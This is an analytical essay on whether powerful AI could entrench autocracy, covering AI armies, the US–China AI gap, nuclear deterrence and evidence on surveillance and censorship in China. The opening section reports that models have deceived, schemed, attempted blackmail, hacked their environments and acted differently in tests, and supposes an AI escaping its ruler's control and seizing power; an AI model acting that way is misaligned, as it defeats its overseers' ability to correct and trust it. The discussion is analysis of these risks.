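A dictator who replaces his soldiers with AI no longer depends on a large number of people who might refuse an order, but he has to trust one system and the engineers who built it. The engineers could hide an instruction in the system that makes it obey them, or a foreign intelligence service could find a flaw in it. A mutiny among human troops has to spread from one unit to the next, but identical machines share the same flaws, so an attack that worked on one could work on all of them at once.

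The AI might also act against everyone's intentions, including the engineers'. Amodei describes training a model as closer to growing something than to building it, and says researchers have already seen models deceive, scheme, attempt blackmail and cheat by hacking their software environments. He adds that models can behave differently in tests and in real use. The ruler would therefore struggle to know in advance whether his army would obey him.

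Rulers could reduce these dangers by dividing the work among rival teams, using some AI systems to watch others, and keeping human guards around the datacentres. Each of these measures brings back some of the dependence on people that AI was supposed to end. Solving the technical problem of making AI reliably follow its makers' intentions would also help dictators. Safety research, though necessary for other reasons, therefore does not protect against this kind of rule.

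An unreliable AI may not help the population either. If it escaped the ruler's control, it could take power itself and be even harder to remove than he was. A weakness that outsiders could exploit would offer more hope, but the person most likely to find it might be a rival within the regime who wanted the AI for himself. Even without such AI, more than half of the autocratic breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy.

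### Does a dictatorship need an open economy?

Rulers who close their country to foreign ideas may also slow its growth, which could threaten their hold on power. Earlier research by Adam Przeworski and others concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues object that this research measured only whether dictatorships became democracies, and so missed all the cases in which a crisis replaced one dictatorship with another. According to Majalla, economic crises often hasten a dictator's fall, although a ruler with a strong network of supporters to reward can limit the damage.

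China's growth has already weakened the claim that a country needs political freedom to get rich. After Mao, the Communist Party opened the economy while keeping its monopoly on power, and the country became much richer. But that growth depended on contact with the outside world, including trade, foreign technology and students who went abroad. Powerful AI might replace some of this contact. A government with millions of AI scientists would have less need for free universities or visiting experts, and it could keep developing new technology while blocking its citizens' access to foreign news.

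It is uncertain how well this would work. Scientists need experiments and honest results, and a government that punishes officials for reporting bad harvests may also get false numbers from its factories and laboratories. Producers also need to learn what people want, which is difficult if people are afraid to complain. Even if these problems didn't shrink the economy, they might let freer countries grow faster, which would matter as long as such countries existed and were strong enough to put pressure on the regime.

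AI could also weaken the population's power over its rulers. Dictators reward their supporters and tolerate an educated middle class partly because they need both to run the country. If machines did most of the work, a ruler could keep the economy growing and ignore the people who used to run it. This is a more remote possibility than better surveillance because it requires machines that can replace most workers, including manual workers.

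### Would stronger rivals help the population?

One reply to these fears is that defences will improve along with the tools of repression. People could shoot down drones with their own drones, protect their computers with better software, and learn to recognise propaganda. Amodei answers that such defences will work only for those who have AI comparable to the attacker's. The United States and China might have that against each other, but a Chinese citizen would not have it against the Chinese government.

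For this reason he thinks a balance of power among states, like the one in Orwell's novel, is not enough. Foreigners have offered little protection in the past, judging roughly by Svolik's table, in which only 16 of the 303 dictators fell to foreign intervention. Nuclear weapons would make such intervention even rarer against a country like China.

Citizens might get hold of powerful AI themselves, perhaps from a leaked model or a foreign service that their government could not block. Even a single copy could help a dissident hide messages or plan a strike. But much of AI's power comes from running many copies at once, and the state would own the datacentres. A few thousand people with one copy each would face a government that runs millions and controls the country's cameras and telephone networks.

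The population has its best chance of resisting a dictator before machines can replace the people he relies on. Until then, he needs workers, officials and police, all of whom can refuse to obey, and his colleagues still have troops they could use to remove him.

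## Could an autocracy that led in AI dictate terms to the rest of the world?

A dictator who no longer feared his own people would still have to deal with foreign governments. To impose his terms on them by force, he would have to turn a lead in AI into better weapons, overpower states that have nuclear bombs, and keep control of the countries he defeated. He might also get much of what he wanted without fighting, by making other countries dependent on his technology.

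### How a small lead could grow

Suppose one laboratory is six months behind another on the same path. While people do the research, the leader's advantage amounts to half a year of ordinary progress. If its AI then starts doing research ten times as fast, the leader makes five years of ordinary progress in the six months before its rival reaches the same point. Aschenbrenner expects the leader to use such systems to invent weapons and improve robots. Robot factories could then build more robot factories, and he thinks the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. The leader would have more and better weapons, perhaps millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

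In this example the follower reaches every stage six months after the leader, including the stage at which its own research speeds up. The gap in ability becomes enormous, but the leader has only six months to use it. To get more time, the leader would need something the follower lacks, such as many more chips, or would have to sabotage the follower's work. If progress slows, perhaps because researchers run short of chips for their experiments, the follower catches up.

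China is at a disadvantage because it has fewer chips. Parrack argues that America's ninefold advantage in computing power would give it more AI researchers, more experiments at once, and more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. He also considers the possibility that China pools its computing power while American companies cannot. If three American companies split America's computing power equally, each would still have three times as much as the whole Chinese project.

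Stealing a finished American model would not close this gap, since China could run only about a ninth as many copies. Aschenbrenner thinks a Chinese project with a stolen model could still get ahead by taking risks that Americans refused to take. At present, an autocracy would most likely take the lead by stealing a model and acting recklessly, or because democracies slowed down and it did not.

### How large is the lead now?

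Press reports in 2026 differed on the size of the American lead. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed". The China specialist Samm Sacks called the lead "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under pressures that included export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

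Some of the disagreement about the size of the gap comes from the units. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's analysts, gives the gap as a percentage, as does China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. Small percentages can hide large differences. A model that answers 97 percent of questions correctly scores only three points higher than one that answers 94 percent, but makes half as many mistakes. Estimates in months avoid this problem, but any public ranking can miss the strongest systems while companies restrict access to them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

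Caixin Global (2026), summarising the Stanford report, puts the United States ahead in leading models and private investment, and China ahead in research papers and robots. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest Chinese model, took 93 days to match one American system but remained well behind the best.

| Measure | Estimate | Source |
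|---|---|---|
| Performance gap, March 2026 | Best American model 2.7% ahead | Business Today |
| Performance gap, June 2026 | Chinese models 6% behind, down from 9% in May | ChinaTechNews |
| Performance gap, October 2026 | Chinese models about 3% behind | China Daily |
| Time behind, since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Time behind, DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months | NIST |
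| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models | EconoTimes |
| Computing power for AI, October 2026 | United States has about nine times as much | Parrack |
| Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion in the United States | Caixin Global |
| Top research papers | China has 41% | Caixin Global |

No Chinese model leads overall in any of these estimates. Chinese models' best results have come on single tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a world ranking of coding agents in June, yet CAISI (2026) judged that it trailed the American frontier. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in July, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The gap in public models narrowed during the first half of 2026, but Ahmed's report suggests that it may widen again.

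China leads the United States in manufacturing. It installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and its factories make nearly 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods by value, against about 17 percent for American factories. Evidence on the adoption of Chinese AI models is mixed. Anthropic says businesses have been slower to adopt open Chinese models than closed ones, but *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models.

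### Could rivals copy the leader?

Followers in AI have usually caught up within months, but Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in two tests of cyberattack skill. In July 2026, three months after Anthropic introduced Mythos, UK AISI and CAISI set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished in six and seven. Another test asked models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control of their target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

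A few months' lead therefore gave American models a near-monopoly on the hardest attacks but not on easier ones. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test does not show how these models would do against a well-guarded power grid.

Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. An autocracy whose companies published their best models would have no monopoly to exploit. But Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private.

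Copying can help a country catch up with the leader but not pass it, because a country in first place has nobody ahead of it to copy. A lasting Chinese lead would therefore have to come mostly from what tilmanr and Schaeffer call "homegrown capabilities", meaning China's own chips, data and researchers, and of these it lacks chips.

Believers in a decisive advantage reply that recursive self-improvement would end easy copying. Distillation works only while companies sell access to their models, so a government that used its best system only for research inside one laboratory would give rivals no answers to train on. Rivals would have to steal the model itself, and they might not know how far behind they were. This is a good reply, but the government would also give up most of the money and practical experience that come from selling AI.

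### From a better model to a better army

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead wins wars is the Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers as well-entrenched defenders, but the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers.

The comparison leaves out how poorly the Iraqi army fought. In *Victory Misplaced* (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued that advanced weapons produced such one-sided losses because the opponent was unskilled. Iraqi crews piled loose sand in front of their tanks, which revealed their positions to the Americans but did not stop a shell. Coalition aircraft had also bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. With the same technological lead, the coalition might have suffered much heavier losses in defeating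 a competent army.

The coalition also had the limited aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait, and it left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. The United States later overthrew him and the Taliban government in Afghanistan with an even larger technological lead, but then spent years fighting insurgents, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021. An occupier with robot police and AI surveillance might do better, but it would have to install them in a hostile country where it had no informers, records or local officials.

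Any victory also depends on turning an invention into a working army in time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. It takes time to turn a new method into useful products, and longer for organisations to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding finds that the countries that rose furthest were those that spread new technologies most widely through their economies, even when they hadn't invented them.

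The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people had adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers. In late 2025, members of both camps agreed in a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do everything people can, and that AI with that ability would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. They still disagree, mostly about how soon that will happen. The rapid progress of 2026 has strengthened the case for an early date, but it is weaker evidence about how fast factories and armies can change.

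Narayanan and Kapoor also left military AI out of their analysis, and armies at war can adopt inventions quickly. Within three years of Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine went from improvised workshops to making more than a million small drones a year. Anthropic thinks a regime could field a new ability to target or to coordinate drone swarms in weeks. That may be true of software for drones an army already owns, but building millions of new drones takes longer. An enemy can also respond quickly. Russia expanded its own drone production, and neither side broke through.

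The speed of deployment matters because a leader may have only months before its rivals catch up. Aschenbrenner admits that "many frictions" could slow deployment. To argue that a lead of months might be enough, he relies on weapons that need little manufacturing: hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small swarms of drones that threaten its leaders and their families, and engineered diseases.

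In September Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard's objection that a better model does not supply factories or crews applies less to China, which already has much of the necessary industry. If China also had the best AI, it could probably produce a drone army sooner than the United States could with the same lead. The objection therefore casts more doubt on whether an American lead would be decisive than on whether a Chinese one would.

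### Could AI defeat nuclear weapons?

An autocracy with a much stronger military would still have to worry about American, British and French nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner describes several ways it might neutralize them. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of drones the size of a mouse could slip into a country and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. AI might find a way to disable every warhead remotely. Amodei adds that AI could manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches.

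An attack on nuclear-armed submarines would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the United States has eight submarines at sea, each carrying about 90 warheads, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 66 percent chance of destroying all eight, and one surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine, there is an 8 percent chance that at least one survives. In reality the chances would be linked. A sensor that could find one submarine could probably find the others, which would help the attacker, but an unnoticed fault in the attacker's system might leave all eight untouched.

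Missile defence has the same difficulty. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when defenders stopped about 99 percent of some 300 missiles and drones. If the United States launched 1,500 warheads and defences stopped 99 percent, 15 would still reach their targets. Iran's attack included many slow drones, which are much easier to shoot down than ballistic missiles. When Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel that October, some hit an air base.

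Specialists disagree about how safe nuclear forces are from attack. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that these forces were becoming easier to destroy even without advanced AI. They calculated that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance by 2017, and they expected better sensors to make mobile weapons easier to find. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn held workshops with nuclear and AI experts for RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Some participants feared that AI would expose hidden weapons, others doubted that it would ever be good enough to do so, and others thought an enemy could fool it with decoys or false data.

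Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more confident that deterrence would survive. In a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, they argued that finding submarines and stopping missiles would remain physically difficult even with AI, and that defenders could improve their countermeasures. An attacker would need to be sure of success against all of a rival's weapons at once, and it could never rehearse the whole attack. This seems the stronger position for AI that is only somewhat better than today's. It is much less certain against superintelligence, since nobody can list the methods it might invent, but a superintelligence could not rehearse the whole attack either, so a dictator would have to risk his own survival on its untested plan.

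Amodei accepts that deterrence may hold, but he thinks it could also fail while nuclear arsenals remain intact. A country might attack with drones and dare its victim to respond with nuclear weapons, and the victim's leaders might be unwilling to do so even if the drones could conquer them. Or an attacker might take over a country gradually through surveillance and propaganda, with no obvious moment for a nuclear response. He also worries that two countries might judge the strength of deterrence differently, which could make a war more likely.

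Threats of this kind worked badly for attackers during the Cold War, because neither side could be sure what the other would tolerate. The same uncertainty would help protect a democracy today, since a dictator could not be sure it would back down. He would be most likely to test its resolve over territory that mattered less to it, so countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally would be in the most danger. An autocracy with much better AI could perhaps dictate terms to many of them while the nuclear powers remained independent, which would be a disaster for those countries but not a world dictatorship.

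### What America did with a nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. If a monopoly on the most powerful weapon lets a country control the world, the United States should have controlled it during those four years.

When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it had much less than the power to dictate terms to the rest of the world. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control and required the United States to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and went on to install communist governments across eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June it blockaded the western half of Berlin. The Americans supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of threatening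 Moscow with destruction. They did send bombers of the type that had dropped the atomic bombs to Britain as a warning, and the monopoly may have helped to discourage a Soviet attack on western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin planned one.

The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and each took 39 men more than two days to assemble. The Soviet army in Europe was much larger than the American one. The United States could not have governed the Soviet Union with atomic bombs, even after destroying its cities. Soviet spies inside the American bomb project helped shorten the monopoly, much as Aschenbrenner expects theft to shorten a lead in AI.

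Proponents can fairly say that superintelligence would be different from nuclear weapons. It could guard prisoners, read messages and run factories as well as destroy things, so the winner could occupy the countries it defeated. It could also break into a rival's datacentres and stop the rival from building its own superintelligence, whereas the United States could not have ended the Soviet nuclear project without war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, but no American government tried it. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from values and how much from weakness, and an autocracy might show less of it.

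The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 counts against the idea that a monopoly gives control automatically. To gain control, the monopolist must have enough of the weapon, be able to occupy as well as destroy, and be willing to act before the monopoly ends. American leaders had four years and met none of these conditions fully. A leader in AI might meet all three, but at the present gap between models it would have only months to act.

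### Influence without conquest

An autocracy could gain power over other countries by selling them AI. Anthropic describes four fronts in the competition: how good a country's models are, how widely its own economy uses them, how widely the rest of the world uses them, and whether the country stays politically stable while AI changes its economy. Anthropic thinks model quality matters most, but in its pessimistic scenario China gains influence by exporting datacentres built with older chips, which it can spare because American chips meet part of its own needs.

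Price already gives buyers a reason to choose Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report that found them drastically cheaper to use. NIST's results were more mixed, with DeepSeek V4 costing less than the most competitive American model on five of seven tests. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

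A foreign supplier of AI might read its customers' data, cut them off in a dispute, or build political censorship into the answers. It could also get other countries to adopt technical standards that favour its own companies. Its power over customers depends on what it sells. A hospital that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them even if Beijing objects, so open models give China less control than datacentres run by Chinese companies. China would therefore gain more power over those who depended on its best models if it kept them private.

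This kind of influence is real, but a buyer can usually escape it. In 2020 Britain ordered its telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The process is slow and expensive, but a country that can replace a supplier in seven years without a war or a revolution is not locked in.

The danger is greater where a government buys AI to control its own people. Amodei thinks the permanent repression he fears in China may also be the default outcome in autocracies that import Chinese surveillance technology. Their rulers would not need to take orders from Beijing, and might keep the system running even if relations with China broke down. Unlike the British, their citizens could not vote to change suppliers.

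## What has AI done for repression in China so far?

China's own police were the first to use the surveillance systems it sells abroad, and they have used them most heavily in Xinjiang. Leaked files and the code of a police app show in unusual detail how the work there was divided between machines and people. Economists have also compared what police across China bought with where people protested, which gives some idea of whether the technology works.

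### How the Xinjiang system picked its suspects

In March 2016 a state-owned military contractor announced that it would build a system to predict terrorism from records of people's everyday behaviour. The result was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database that covers everyone in Xinjiang and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how it worked. Human Rights Watch had obtained the phone app that connected officials to the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it.

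The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and devices that log nearby phones. Officials typed in much of the rest, including people's height, blood type and car colour. The platform then searched the data for unusual behaviour, such as using a phone registered to another person, consuming more electricity than normal or leaving home territory without permission. Avoiding one's own front door could also count against someone. A nearby officer would receive an order to investigate and report back through the app. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of person for special attention.

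Much of this technology was simple. Human Rights Watch found that many of the rules were basic conditions, for example that an officer should investigate if a car's driver is not its registered owner. It could not establish whether the central system also used more advanced methods. Some of the cameras recognised faces, but Xinjiang mainly shows what a police force can do with a huge database and very few legal limits.

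Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform picked out in Aksu prefecture, all apparently Uyghurs. Officials detained one woman because of four phone calls from a foreign number, which turned out to belong to her sister. Others on the list had studied the Quran without permission, had repeatedly switched off their phones, or were simply young and "untrustworthy". One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Officials cited terrorism or extremism in about a tenth of cases, but did not accuse any of these people of violence. Most of them were related to someone else under suspicion.

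Secret police bulletins from June 2017, published in 2019 by the investigative journalism consortium ICIJ, show how quickly suspicion led to detention. In one week the platform flagged 24,412 people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested another 706, about two in three overall. Officials could not find some of the others, and some had died but their identity cards were still in use. The Chinese government called the documents a fabrication and described the camps as vocational training centres that had ended terrorism in the region.

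Accuracy hardly mattered, because Xinjiang's police did not have to prove their suspicions in court.

### What the police and the camps did

Chen Quanguo, who had built a dense network of street-corner police stations in Tibet, became party secretary of Xinjiang in August 2016. Over the next year the region advertised 90,866 security jobs, nearly twelve times as many as in 2009, when deadly riots broke out in its capital. China Brief's *Chen Quanguo*, which counted the advertisements, estimates that Xinjiang set up about 7,500 such stations. Advertisements overstate hiring, and in a 2017 sample the police filled only 63 percent of assistant officer positions, but the increase was still very large. An estimate cited in the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* puts Xinjiang at 478 police per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 nationally. The authorities also sent 200,000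 officials from government offices and state companies to visit people's homes, and some of them stayed with Muslim families.

The platform created work for all these people. An official who helped run it told Human Rights Watch that local arrest quotas led his colleagues to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later the officials grew tired of the checks and began asking leading questions to close cases quickly. "Everyone wants to leave, nobody is doing this work properly," he said. During the campaign, the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal. The app also scored officials on how well they did their tasks, which helped the government supervise the enforcers it still relied on.

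Armed police guarded the internment camps in Xinjiang. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) analyses documents that a hacker took from police computers in two counties. The documents include spreadsheets on about 286,000 people in Konasheher, nearly the county's whole population. More than 12 percent of the county's ethnic minority adults were in a camp, detention centre or prison in 2018, 64 times the national imprisonment rate. The camp guards carried military assault rifles, and senior officials told them to shoot people who tried to escape. A leaked speech by China's minister of public security, described by ChinaFile, supports estimates that the state interned between one and two million people across the region.

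Adrian Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, which campaigns against communist governments. He concedes that someone could mix forgeries into a leak to discredit research, but this leak would be very hard to forge because it contains thousands of photographs of detainees and police. Leaks that came out by different routes also agree with each other, and Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 immediate family members on the Aksu list. Nearly all these files date from before 2020, so they are much better evidence of the campaign at its height than of conditions in Xinjiang today.

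History suggests that mass repression does not require modern surveillance technology, contrary to Anthropic's claim that such technology in Xinjiang made possible repression "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". In February 1944 Stalin's secret police deported almost half a million Chechens and Ingush in little more than a week, using paper lists and about 100,000 men. Mao's government tied people to their registered home districts without computers.

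The technology made control more selective. Human Rights Watch compares Xinjiang to Mao's China but adds that the new system works "in a graded manner". Checkpoints could stop particular people while letting most workers and goods through. Even so, according to China Brief, the checkpoints nearly doubled travel times, many businesses went bankrupt, and some of the region's Han Chinese residents were desperate to leave.

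### Does facial recognition stop protests?

Xinjiang shows how the police used their tools but not how much difference the tools made, because so much changed there at once. The best evidence on the effect of such tools comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition across China. It examines whether AI helps an autocracy keep control, and whether an autocracy's demand for control helps its AI industry.

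The economists combined several sets of records. From a database of news coverage around the world, they took 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats of protest between 2014 and 2020. Among almost three million government contracts, they found 28,023 purchases by security agencies from facial-recognition companies. In one of these, police in the northern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The economists also collected records of the software that 7,837 companies had registered with the government, and of those companies' export deals.

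They found that police bought more facial recognition after unrest. In a prefecture, an area between a county and a province in size, about 18 more incidents than usual in one quarter were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose very little just before unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits did desk work.

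It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make AI appear to cause protests. To avoid this, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people gather and which police cannot control. They used 18 measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind, to work out which conditions tended to produce unrest in one place when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether similar weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI.

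It did. The table gives the main results in standard deviations, which measure how much prefectures normally differ from one another and from quarter to quarter.

| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Unrest rises by one standard deviation | Police buy 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter, or 0.35 to 0.38 when the estimate uses only unrest predicted by the weather |
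| Police have one standard deviation more AI | Protest-friendly weather produces about a quarter less unrest |
| Police have one standard deviation more of AI and cameras combined | Protest-friendly weather has about half its usual effect on unrest |
| A company wins its first police contract after local unrest | It makes about 10 more software products over two years, about half of them for commercial customers |
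| The same contract | The company's chance of starting to export roughly triples, from a very low level |

Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services. This suggests that the reduction came from police use of AI, not from the areas involved being richer or better governed.

Companies benefited partly because police contracts gave them access to huge amounts of government data, which they could also use to train products for shops and banks. Before winning these contracts, the firms had been developing software at the same pace as others. They also outperformed firms that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. By the time of the study, Chinese companies held the top four places in the American government's ranking of facial-recognition accuracy.

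Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can reinforce each other, because unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI reduces unrest, and the contracts help companies build better AI. They measured each of these links separately, but not the whole repeating cycle. If AI does reduce unrest, the police should eventually buy less of it, unless they keep buying as a precaution.

The effect on protest is also less certain than the effect on purchases. Some versions of the estimate are only just statistically significant. The study counts contracts and has no data on how police used what they bought. Most importantly, it measures protests that depend on the weather, and people who would stay home because of thunder are probably easier to deter than people who would turn out in any conditions. The economists say they are not claiming that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

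### Arrests in place of benefits

Before facial recognition became common, police databases had already changed how local governments in China treated people. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a national police information network begun around 2000. Counties adopted its surveillance systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had them with changes in counties that did not. Surveillance led counties to arrest more political activists and spend more on public security, but to provide fewer public goods.

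Xu's explanation is that a government unable to identify its opponents has to keep nearly everyone reasonably content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everybody else. If he is right, surveillance harms even people who never think of protesting, because the government has less reason to spend money on keeping them content.

His result also complicates the idea that technology makes repression cheap. Police departments that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers, but counties with better surveillance spent more on security overall. The saving may come mostly from spending less on schools, clinics and other services that a worried government would otherwise have paid for.

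In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings in several rural banks planned to protest in the city of Zhengzhou. Officials turned the health codes on 1,317 people's phones red, as if they had been exposed to Covid, which stopped them from travelling. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five of the people responsible. The officials had abused a database and used no advanced AI.

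In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where many residents had spent months under lockdown. Crowds protested there, even though Urumqi is one of the most closely watched cities in the world, and protests followed in Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere. Police used phone data to trace many of the protesters afterwards, but they had not prevented the protests. Less than two weeks after the fire, the government began to abandon its lockdown policy.

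### What language models have added

Most of the evidence above predates chatbots. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 percent of them and Baidu's refused 32 percent, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. They were more evasive than the foreign models even when questioned in English, which suggests that censored Chinese text was not the only cause and that their makers trained them to avoid these subjects.

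Censorship extends to pictures. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and found several layers of censorship, according to StratNews Global's *China Turns AI Into Global Control Machinery*. The test was part of *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which also covers the use of AI in policing and the courts, the monitoring of public opinion in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, and systems that delete online posts within seconds.

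Censorship inside a model is easier to undo than censorship of a website if the developer publishes the model's weights. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the original avoided, and released the new version. That helps users abroad much more than people in China, most of whom will use the official app.

A leak showed how censors might use language models. In 2025 TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found an unprotected database of 133,000 examples of sensitive content, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police, prepared for a language model that would flag similar material. Older filters search for forbidden words, which people get around with puns and nicknames. A language model can recognise a complaint that uses none of those words, so this kind of evasion should become harder. Nobody outside the censorship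 system has measured how much harder, or how many human censors the models have replaced.

American companies sometimes see Chinese officials using their products. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to search Western social media for calls to protest against China. In October 2025 it described a user who wanted help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and flag travel by Uyghurs. In February 2026 it reported that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to keep notes on a campaign against dissidents abroad that involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

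These reports are better evidence than rumour because OpenAI can see what its users typed. But OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so it sees only the users there who get around the restrictions, and a draft proposal does not prove that anyone built the system. Most Chinese police who use language models presumably use Chinese ones, and no American company can observe that use.

ASPI also has an interest in the subject. Australia's defence department has been one of its main funders, and Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025) records that the foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, supported the report. Other researchers can repeat the image tests, so these interests are no reason to dismiss them, but they do call for more care with broad judgements, such as the claim by Fergus Ryan, the report's lead author,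 in CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). Tests of models' answers do not show whether people in China believe them.

An article by ASPI researchers in The Strategist, *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), also objects to how technology companies use the term "AI safety". The term usually covers chatbots that encourage crime or self-harm but not abuse by governments, so a model could pass every ordinary safety test and still be highly effective at censorship.

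### There is no national citizen score

The Chinese government does not give every citizen a single score that goes up or down with their behaviour and determines what they may do, although this is the best-known story about Chinese surveillance and many people believe it. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, and Vincent Brussee, a researcher who has written a book on the subject, have both shown that no such score exists.

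*Social credit* is a loose name for several things. A 2014 government plan aimed to make people and companies more trustworthy, and much of what followed concerns businesses that sell unsafe food, evade taxes or break contracts. Courts also keep a public blacklist of people who have failed to obey judgments, usually by not paying debts. People on the list can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. This is a severe punishment, but it follows from a court judgment, not from an algorithm that rates character.

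Some of the confusion comes from Sesame Credit, a score that an affiliate of the technology company Alibaba offered to its customers. It worked somewhat like a loyalty scheme and was never a government rating. A few cities did try scoring their residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started people at 1,000 points, then added points for things like volunteering and deducted them for things like traffic offences. Brussee found that local schemes were fragmented, often relied on officials filling in records by hand, and had little effect on most people's lives. Since 2020 the central government has also tried to limit what local authorities may record and punish.

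Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed about 2,200 internet users in China and found that 80 percent approved of these systems. In a later experiment by Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao, support fell when people learned that the government could use the systems for repression. Approval in a country with a censored press is therefore weak evidence of what people would accept if they knew more.

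The mistake matters because it directs attention to the wrong danger. A low score that kept someone off a train would be unpleasant, but people were held in Xinjiang's camps because the police had a list and the power to detain anyone on it, and this did not require the platform to score anyone.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance technology?

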